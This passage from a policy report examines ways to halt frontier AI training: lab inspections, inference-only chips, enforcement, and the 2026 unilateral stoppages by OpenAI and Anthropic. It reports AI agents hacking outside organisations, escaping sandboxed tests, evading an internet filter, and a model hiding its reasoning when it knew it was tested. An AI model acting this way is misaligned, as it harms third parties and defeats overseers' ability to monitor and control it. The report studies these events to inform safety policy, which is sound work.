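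Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, replied a week later that it wouldn't. Their proposal, from the Center for AI Safety, is Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside both countries' leading AI companies. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity, but couldn't change anything. Much of the system already exists, because AI companies log their experiments in detail and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents could search these records and pass suspicious entries to the inspectors.

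Inspectors with this access could enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips. They could see whether a large job was improving a new model or testing the safety of an old one, limit how long AI agents worked unsupervised, and stop AI systems from starting training runs. At Marlow, they could ask an engineer why a supposed customer job was changing a model's weights. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that physical access could often replace technology that wasn't ready. Whole-Lab Inspection takes this idea much further, and it answers the claim that governments can do nothing until better chips arrive.

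Inspection would expose trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these leak anyway, because staff change jobs and talk freely, and foreign governments can hack the companies or bribe insiders. This is partly true, but a spy usually gets only some of the documents and takes a risk to get them, while an inspector could legally see everything for years. The country with the better methods would also reveal more than it learned. Those methods would be less useful during a halt, since nobody could use them in a large run, but they would regain their value when it ended.

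The weights need separate protection from theft. They aren't on Choussat and Khoja's list of what inspectors would read, so a company could keep them on systems that inspectors can't copy from. The MIRI draft also bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a monitored training site. Measures like these would reduce the risk of theft but would also give a dishonest company places to hide things.

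Hidden state projects are a harder problem. Inspectors at Marlow wouldn't learn about a military programme that used other chips and other staff. Choussat and Khoja suggest demanding production and sales records from chipmakers, subtracting the chips at declared sites from the total, and using satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest. They think this would let both countries count the chips confidently. But buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to have kept honest records, and even by the lowest estimate, enough chips have been smuggled into China for two runs the size of Grok 4's.

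Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have legitimate computers that they won't show to a rival. The MIRI draft would allow fewer foreign visits to these sites and rely more on automatic monitoring, but the automatic methods that could withstand a determined state still need years of research. Until they exist, governments could keep AI chips out of secret sites, switch the chips off and seal them, or accept some uncertainty about what the chips are doing. Whole-Lab Inspection could make a halt by known companies credible within months if both governments wanted it, but it would give much weaker assurance about their armed forces.

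### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted warheads. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, they carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. This is good evidence that bitter rivals will admit each other to secret sites when both expect to gain from it. Counting is enough for a treaty on missiles, but it is only the first step in checking a halt. Inspectors would also need to know how chips are being used, because the same chip can switch from permitted to banned work within hours. They might also manage to take home a copy of a model's weights, which they could not do with a missile.

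The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a more similar task, because nuclear material also has peaceful uses. It monitors more than 700 declared sites, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and its experience shows that continuous monitoring of commercial plants can become routine. But foreign intelligence led it to undeclared activities in Iran and North Korea, which shows how much inspectors depend on outside help. Nuclear material gives off radiation that instruments can detect, but a forbidden calculation leaves no comparable trace in the building where it ran.

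The 2015 Iran deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges to keep it about a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that other states could respond if it broke the agreement. A halt that left AI chips in place would give much less warning. A state with enough chips could expel the inspectors and finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that dismantling the chips and their supply chain would extend the period to a decade or more, but they decided that the benefits of using existing models justified the shorter warning.

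Good inspections aren't enough to keep an agreement in force. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran was also under heavy sanctions and much weaker than China or the United States, and nobody could put the same pressure on either of them.

Negotiators have sometimes dealt with weak verification by banning less. The 1963 test-ban treaty allowed underground nuclear explosions because the parties had trouble detecting them. The equivalent for AI would be a high limit on training, which inspectors could check with existing methods. It would permit more dangerous models, but might be worth more than a strict limit that neither side believed the other was keeping.

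### If a state refuses

Under the MIRI draft, parties would first use trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, any party could take "protective actions" against a state, even one that had never joined, that it credibly believed was developing superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat had gone. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

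Recent precedents include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries' bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. A state that had promised not to retaliate might do so anyway once it was attacked, and a state outside the agreement wouldn't have made that promise.

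Weak verification adds to this danger. A government might attack because it misread heat or power data from an ordinary commercial site, or use a vague suspicion as an excuse to damage a rival's industry. Under the draft, the Executive Council would review each action, but it can act only by consensus, and the attacker may be a member. Scher and colleagues call force a last resort and argue that stating the rules in advance would deter violations. That might work against smaller states. Between the two largest powers, a threat to resume training is more believable than a threat of force. Carrying it out would kill no one, but it would end the halt.

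If one country refuses inspectors, Choussat and Khoja suggest quieter methods, such as imposing export controls, corrupting training data or damaging GPUs with malware. They also warn that retaliatory sabotage in an AI race could escalate into wider conflict, and their own fallback seems to carry the same risk.

Sanctions also have limits. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite them. The MIRI draft would therefore make a state give up its large clusters before leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as a switch inside each country's data centres that would let the other country permanently disable the chips. This would make breaking the agreement much harder, but it would also let a rival shut down a large part of a country's economy in an unrelated dispute.

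### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Some proposals to governments in 2026 were much more modest. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, argued for American and Chinese exchanges on testing and safety. It noted that China already requires companies to register and test models, so it has officials with practical experience of supervising AI developers. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, urged the two countries to use their leaders' September meeting to start creating more time for research on controlling AI.

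After President Trump and President Xi Jinping reached an agreement at that meeting, their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The dialogue would next meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) are nearly identical, except that the U.S. text says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text says "AI". Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions limits on training, a count of chips or inspections.

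Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press. Auditors could eventually give Washington a better view of what American companies are training, but they would do little to reassure Beijing unless it could check their work.

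In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi would advance the US-China dialogue on AI in Shenzhen, where the Asia-Pacific summit took place on 18 and 19 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said they would keep competing and should have no illusions about their differences.

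An incident channel and shared testing methods resemble the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues propose as the first step in a staged version of their agreement. Officials who regularly discuss accidents may find it easier to discuss inspections later. But both countries can exchange test methods without slowing their training, and neither has yet offered to let the other count its chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

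## Could chips be made that run models but cannot train them?

Inspectors would have an easier job if most AI chips couldn't train a large model. They could stop asking what Marlow's 150,000 chips were computing, because serving customers would be the only thing the chips did well. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, published a working paper that proposes a "hardwired pause", a halt based on such chips.

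### The hardwired pause

As the three Berkeley academics describe it in Mint, and as Fithian and Holliday explain in an interview with Nautilus, the plan has five parts:

1. Factories stop making training-capable chips, such as the ones Nvidia sells today.
2. They make inference-only chips instead.
3. Governments find and register the vast majority of the chips already sold, and check that nobody is training on them.
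4. As inference-only chips become plentiful, owners retire the old ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.
5. A few internationally governed "scientific preserves" keep training-capable chips for research that scientists declare and carry out in the open.

Holliday expects the pause to last about ten years. The column's estimate is a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Both estimates assume that the United States and China want to pause and can check on each other, even if they don't trust each other.

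Stopping production of chips that can train matters even while everyone obeys the rules. *Plan A*, a rival proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the two countries pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 and train only in audited data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models that plan, finds that if the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, the later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs to overtake the frozen frontier. Under the hardwired pause, the number of chips that can train would stop growing and then fall.

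### What training needs that inference doesn't

Each layer of a model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W to produce an output, y = Wx. In inference, the chip passes y to the next layer and can discard most of what it has just computed. In training, it must also work out how to change W. Let g stand for how much the final error would change with each number in y. The chip then computes:

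signal sent back to the previous layer = Wᵀg

change to the weights = −η × gxᵀ

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The second line uses x again, so the chips must store every layer's input, called its activations, until the backward pass reaches that layer. They also store running averages of earlier changes. A common training recipe takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, not counting activations, compared with two bytes or fewer for inference. After each step the chips overwrite all the weights. Tens of thousands of chips must share their results before the next step can begin, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*.

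A designer could leave out any of these features. The weights could sit in memory that the chip can read but not write, or in flash memory, which wears out after a limited number of writes. The blog extrasmall0 describes a proposal for stacked flash, intended to hold such fixed weights, with ten times the capacity of today's high-bandwidth memory. The chip could also have too little memory for activations, or links too slow for a large cluster. Or it could handle only very low-precision numbers, since training usually needs more precision to record small changes to the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that 8-bit numbers are standard on recent chips for both training and inference, so this last barrier is getting weaker.

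The arithmetic is harder to remove. Both lines above are matrix multiplications, and inference depends on the same operation. Patel and Singh point out that a model reading a user's prompt processes all the tokens at once in large matrix multiplications, which still require fast hardware. A chip flexible enough to run many different models will therefore contain much of the hardware that training requires.

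Chips sold for inference today are not designed to prevent training. Microsoft's Maia 200 is mainly for inference, and Google has said it will make separate chips for training and inference, according to The Daily Upside's *In AI Chip Race, Nvidia’s Biggest Customers Become Competitors*. Both companies are doing this to save money. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), which covers mainly inference chips, found that many of them could also train models. A treaty would need a test to show that a chip can't train models, because being sold for inference doesn't show that.

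Alternatively, chips could remain capable of training but need authorisation to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would check for an up-to-date authorisation and stop essential operations without one, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Governments could then switch off a chip whose owner had broken the rules. But an authorised chip could still train models unless the blocks could also identify what it was running.

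### A chip that holds one model

The surest way to prevent a chip from training is to build one model into it permanently. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, unveiled such a chip, the HC1, in early 2026. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The weights are part of the circuit, and according to the company, a single transistor both stores four bits and does the associated multiplication. A small amount of rewritable memory holds the conversation so far.

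Taalas says the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. It puts the cost at 0.75 cents per million tokens, against roughly two cents on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for comparable models. No independent tests had appeared when AI Central's *Hardwired* reported these figures. But a large gain is plausible. Patel and Singh note that fetching a number from separate memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it, and the HC1 never has to fetch its weights.

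The HC1 is far from a frontier product. Taalas stored most of the weights in its own 3-bit format, which makes the answers worse. Standard low-precision formats were unavailable when it began the design, but a second version, due in late 2026 or early 2027, will use a standard 4-bit format. The HC1 also measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area a chipmaking machine can print at once. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, connected well enough to pass each token through all of them. AI Central calls this a much harder engineering problem, and Taalas has not yet shown that it can solve it.

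AMD has agreed to buy Taalas and plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs. Analysts quoted by Network World doubt that many businesses will want the technology. A chip with a model built in becomes outdated when the model does. Taalas says it can switch to a new model in about two months by changing only two of the chip's layers, but that helps only with chips still in the factory. The analysts expect the technology to suit large, stable jobs such as customer service and fraud detection.

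The Berkeley academics reply, persuasively, that model-specific chips are unattractive mainly because frontier models change so often, which they wouldn't do under a pause. A bank could then buy chips containing Astra and expect them to stay competitive for years.

A long pause would create other problems, however. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in the model, its owner couldn't retrain it and might have to replace the hardware. OpenAI would have to give the foundry its weights to have them built into chips. Decisions about which models to approve would be worth a great deal of money. The academics themselves warn that the approved developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them.

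### Replacing the old chips

Designing a new chip typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to *The next phase of artificial intelligence may require very different processors*. Factories would then need to make enough to replace the existing stock. At the recent growth rate, manufacturers will have added about 45 million of the world's 65 million H100-equivalents in 2026 alone. If factories could make inference-only chips at the same rate, replacing the whole stock would take almost a year and a half. With design and testing, the changeover would probably take at least three years. The plan would depend on monitoring the old chips throughout, and Fithian accepts that the tools for this will take time to become reliable.

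Customers might not run short of inference capacity immediately. Positron, which sells inference hardware, says inference is now two-thirds of AI work (Knight 2026, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*). If that is roughly right, ending training would free enough chips to increase inference capacity by half. This one-off gain would be smaller than what the industry has recently been adding every year.

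Fithian expects governments to find nearly all the old chips through sales records and tax returns, and adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Smuggling makes both points less certain. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claimed in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At the Grok 4 run's 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 1.2 million H100s. With the million or so that Chinese companies owned legally, China would have more than the 1.7 million OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, although OpenAI has probably added many since. If the claim is right, those records missed about half of China's chips.

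Inspectors would also have to check every new design, or a customer could order a training chip and describe it as something else. American export rules already include a version of this check, since a rule issued in November bars foundries from relying on the performance figures their customers give them. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers as a result, which threatened the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). So governments can impose such checks quickly, but careless ones would delay many harmless products.

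### Training with inference-only chips

Much of reinforcement learning consists of inference, which an inference-only chip could do. Suppose Marlow's model writes ten attempts at a problem and the engineers train it on the best one. Generating text takes two FLOP per weight per token and training takes six, so the ten attempts take 20 FLOP for every 6 used in the update. About three-quarters of the arithmetic could run on legal chips, and Marlow would need to hide only enough training-capable chips for the rest.

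Developers already mix training and inference. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, told an audience, "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," and said that the company's models are essentially in constant training mode.

Holliday suggests restricting the chips to approved models. This would make the trick much less useful, since every update produces a slightly different model, which the chips would block. A chip like the HC1 couldn't load it at all. Marlow could still collect millions of answers from the approved model and train another model on them elsewhere, but that is ordinary distillation, and all of the new model's training would need training-capable chips.

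Adapters are a more practical way around a fixed model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. In LoRA, the usual method, the chip replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of width 16 has 131,072, less than 1% as many. The HC1's rewritable memory has room for adapters because customers want to tailor the model to their own work.

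Someone with the same weights can train an adapter on a few ordinary GPUs and then copy it to thousands of inference-only chips. An adapter could teach a model a specialised skill or weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. Designers could leave out the chips' adapter memory or make it accept only approved adapters, but then a hospital couldn't adjust the model to its own records without asking a regulator.

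Holliday says models couldn't improve themselves by training successors on inference-only chips. But cheap, fast inference would let companies run many more copies of existing models to do AI research. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that inference is becoming central to advancing AI capabilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests automatically filtering prompts and outputs to catch forbidden research. These filters would work only on monitored chips, however, and running a research model takes relatively few chips.

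### The ten-year claim

The academics worry about runs well beyond Astra's scale. With today's methods, a run of 10^28 FLOP, ten times the rough guess for Astra, would take 2.9 million H100s 100 days at 40% utilization, or about 800,000 of them a year. The table shows how many H100s could match that run in 100 days as training methods improve.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed after 5 years | After 10 years |
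|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 380,000 | 50,000 |
| 2-fold | 90,000 | 2,800 |
| 3-fold | 12,000 | 49 |

If efficiency tripled every year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, the run would need only 10,000 H100s after just over five years. Koopmanschap and Barten think sites smaller than that are hard to find. For the run to stay above that size for ten years, efficiency would have to improve by less than about 1.8 times a year. Progress could slow that much, since researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments, but nobody has shown that it would. If efficiency kept tripling, the pause would last a decade only if almost no training-capable chips remained outside the preserves.

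The same improvement in training methods would erode the protection offered by a chip that trains badly instead of not at all. Suppose an inference-only design made training a hundred times less efficient. If methods improved threefold each year, they would make up for that loss in a little over four years, and by then tens of millions of these chips would be in ordinary data centres. A chip with its weights fixed in the circuit is less convenient, but it would be much safer for a ten-year pause because it can't train at all.

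### Pressure to start production again

The plan keeps the chip factories running, so it would cost less than closing them but be easier to reverse. A foundry that makes inference-only chips could return to its old designs. The first new batch would take some months, and at the production rate of late 2025, the industry would then need about two more months to make enough chips for the 10^28 run. If model-specific chips replaced GPUs, governments could lengthen this warning time by closing factories that only GPUs need. The HC1, for example, uses an older TSMC process and needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so the factories that supply those parts for GPUs could close.

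Many people would want to return to chips that can train models. Nvidia would lose its main product. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has already suggested that the developers' warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks are also a sales pitch. Cloud companies would have to retire equipment they had only recently bought. But anyone who had bought chips containing an approved model would lose money if better models appeared, so the pause would gradually create an industry with a reason to defend it.

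The academics argue that the two countries have reason to resist the temptation to defect because they are in a repeated game. A government that broke the agreement would gain a short lead but lose all the later benefits of cooperation, and monitoring would make a secret lead unlikely. *Agreements Have a Clock* supports part of this argument. In its model, a pause leaves both countries better off, but each still has an incentive to advance secretly. The threat of future losses is also weaker if a government thinks one successful run would give it a lasting advantage, since it might not expect another round.

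They also cite the history of nuclear weapons as a reason to try. Only four more countries have built the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon article written before their proposal, credits this more to American protection of allies than to the treaty. Nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of the hardwired pause itself.

The plan's main assumption does not currently hold for either government. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, while President Xi promoted a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. Chinese researchers quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) prefer targeted safeguards to a slower pace. China would also have to stop producing its own training chips. Alibaba's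 chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan, though he expects it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled important infrastructure. The chips would take years longer, so a government that wanted the option of a hardwired pause would have to pay for the designs before deciding to use them.

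## What happens if one company or one country stops alone?

A company or government that wants a halt can stop its own training runs at once, without a treaty or a new kind of chip, and hope that others follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026, so we have a short record of how companies behave when they do this. Neither the United States nor China has tried it.

### Promises to pause

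No laboratory paused in response to the open letter of March 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't yet training GPT-5 but didn't commit to a pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July.

Later that year Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right in 2025 to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

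In June 2026 Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, as Geo News (2026) reported. The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

### The stoppages of 2026

OpenAI was the first to pause. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

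The extra weeks did not settle whether Astra was safe. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers found that about half the time the model could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Anthropic had a similar problem that summer. It reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, four models had reached real computer systems from tests that should have had no internet access, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password and used it to gain administrator control of a third party's system. Anthropic suspended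 some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, stopped training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

OpenAI's second stop was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a pause on all other training and testing of its most capable models, and on any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, but it is unclear whether it has.

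The longest stop is Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run. In the filing of 26 October, the company told investors that it had chosen to delay the run by more than a month to protect its weights and other secrets from theft. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and gave a second purpose, which was to improve alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). The two accounts are compatible, but some headlines about a halt in training were misleading, because the company had postponed a run that was not due to start until the month after the filing.

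Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

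| Stoppage | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Some reinforcement learning on the latest models | Sales, and preparation of Astra for release |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude's break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Riskier reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Other training and sales |
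| OpenAI, September | Agent evading an internet filter | Announced by 25 September; end unclear | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, November | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Start of one pretraining run | Research, and updates to existing models |

Competitors kept releasing models throughout. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*. Google presented its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause, but restricted access at first, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Less than two weeks before the announcement, Google had disclosed, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in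 May.

Anthropic didn't stop releasing models either. Amodei says the company has paused general release of new advanced models, but it has continued to update its best ones, Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. New versions of both came out on 9 November, in the month the postponed run had been due to start.

### How much a short stop achieves

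These cases show that a company can stop training quickly. OpenAI paused its most capable models about five days after one agent misbehaved. No stop of known length lasted more than about two months, while most of the safety researchers who want a halt think it should last years.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week training delay "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model suggests the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The same model gives a delay of two to four weeks if, throughout the period of rapid automation, Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait before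 using new models in research.

Both men may be right, because Amodei is talking about the company's position in the race and Lifland about when dangerous systems arrive. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so the run that starts in January will use better methods than a November run would have, and the company can use the chips for other work in the meantime. A stop that also covered research and experiments would delay capabilities by much more, but no company has reported one.

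Outsiders also can't confirm much of this. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Its author still believes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is decent evidence of a delay, but Anthropic still decides when its safeguards are good enough to end the delay. OpenAI's pauses are also hard to confirm, because the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI.

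This could change, because Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. These evaluators could check the date of a run and see which jobs were on the chips. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards organisation, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" to replace each company's ad hoc decisions (Fortune, 2026).

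### Why companies don't stop for long

A developer that stops alone falls further behind every week, as its rivals can release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger Zvi, reports that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of its pacing proposals to apply to the whole industry. Zvi also finds that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

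Anthropic could afford a fairly long delay, though not an indefinite one. Zvi counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, which raised another $81 billion. But Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter level of $16.8 billion per quarter. It can pay for this only if sales keep growing fast, which would be hard if it stopped improving its models while others continued.

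Anthropic's share price gives little evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Investors might react very differently to a year-long stop.

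Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for the new science of recombining DNA, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing is the closer comparison because AI developers are competing for hundreds of billions of dollars, while the biologists were competing mostly for scientific credit.

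If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for good, the frontier stands still for at most three months before the rival passes the company's last model. By stopping alone, the leader can delay the frontier only once, and by no more than its lead, unless its example changes what others do. A company in second place delays it even less. Most of the argument about stopping alone is therefore about how the example would affect others.

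### The argument about SURA

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against stopping alone in a widely discussed 2026 post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the others to go on. Its employees should resign, including those who work on safety. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to continue.

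Alexander supports a global pause. In March he had written *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue on Astral Codex Ten in which a supporter keeps proposing a deal with China and an opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral pause that nobody has suggested. He objects to SURA because he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures where things go well, the race continued with careful companies at the front. Those companies could use their lead to make the most powerful systems safer, and release them only when a less careful rival was about to catch up. If the careful companies and their safety staff have already left, that fallback is gone. So a strategy that slightly improves the chance of a global pause could still do harm overall.

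The argument depends on how likely a global pause is, how much stopping alone would improve those odds, and how well the fallback would work. Alexander's critics mostly dispute the third point. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback amounts to racing, because every developer can tell itself that it is the responsible one and must get there first. Buterin is right that an outsider would see little difference between a careful company racing and a careless one. Alexander would presumably answer that the difference appears later, in how the leader uses its last few months. The short stoppages of 2026 can't show whether the leader would then hold back.

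Zvi starts from the principle that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and he doesn't think Alexander has one. He also thinks that public resignations work. The events of September give this some support. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slower pace within days of an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But the summer's break-ins had already made them nervous, so the resignation may have affected the timing of their statements more than their opinions.

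### Stopping on conditions

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training. It therefore keeps its people, its chips and most of its position, which answers much of Alexander's worry about the fallback.

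Irving adds that one company can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. A coordinated pause needs a definition that fits everyone, which could take a long time to negotiate. The first company could start with a convenient definition and tighten it as others joined.

A company could instead promise to pause if its rivals do. Irving disputes that such a promise is easier to obtain, even though it requires no action until the rivals agree. Before acting on it, executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really stopped or were about to. Companies rarely make expensive decisions on that kind of evidence. Anthropic made a pledge of this type in June, and Tech Trenches said it "never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse.

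If Marlow pauses first for six weeks and nobody follows, it loses at most about half of its three-month lead. The risk is worth taking only if the benefit of a wider pause, multiplied by the chance that Marlow's example brings one about, is greater than the cost of failure multiplied by the chance of failure. If the chance of success is one in ten, the benefit must be more than nine times the cost of failure. People who think the race could end in catastrophe are more likely to accept those odds than people who think the dangers are manageable.

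The main advantage of Irving's plan also creates a weakness, because rivals who know that Marlow will resume if they don't join can wait for it to end the pause. A credible conditional pause also needs a way for each company to check whether the others have stopped, and at present they can see very little. Embedded evaluators could help if they were allowed to report to competitors.

Anthropic's current delay resembles Irving's proposal in that the company chose its own definition of the delay and moved staff to alignment work. But Anthropic did not make continuing the delay conditional on rivals matching it, and it did not stop capabilities research, so the delay is a poor test of whether a pause would spread.

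### When a whole country stops

Individual companies do not stop because they would lose customers to competitors. If the US government ordered a halt, American companies would not lose customers to each other, because they would all have to stop. These companies own most of the world's AI chips and train nearly all its leading models. The remaining competition would come from abroad, mainly from China.

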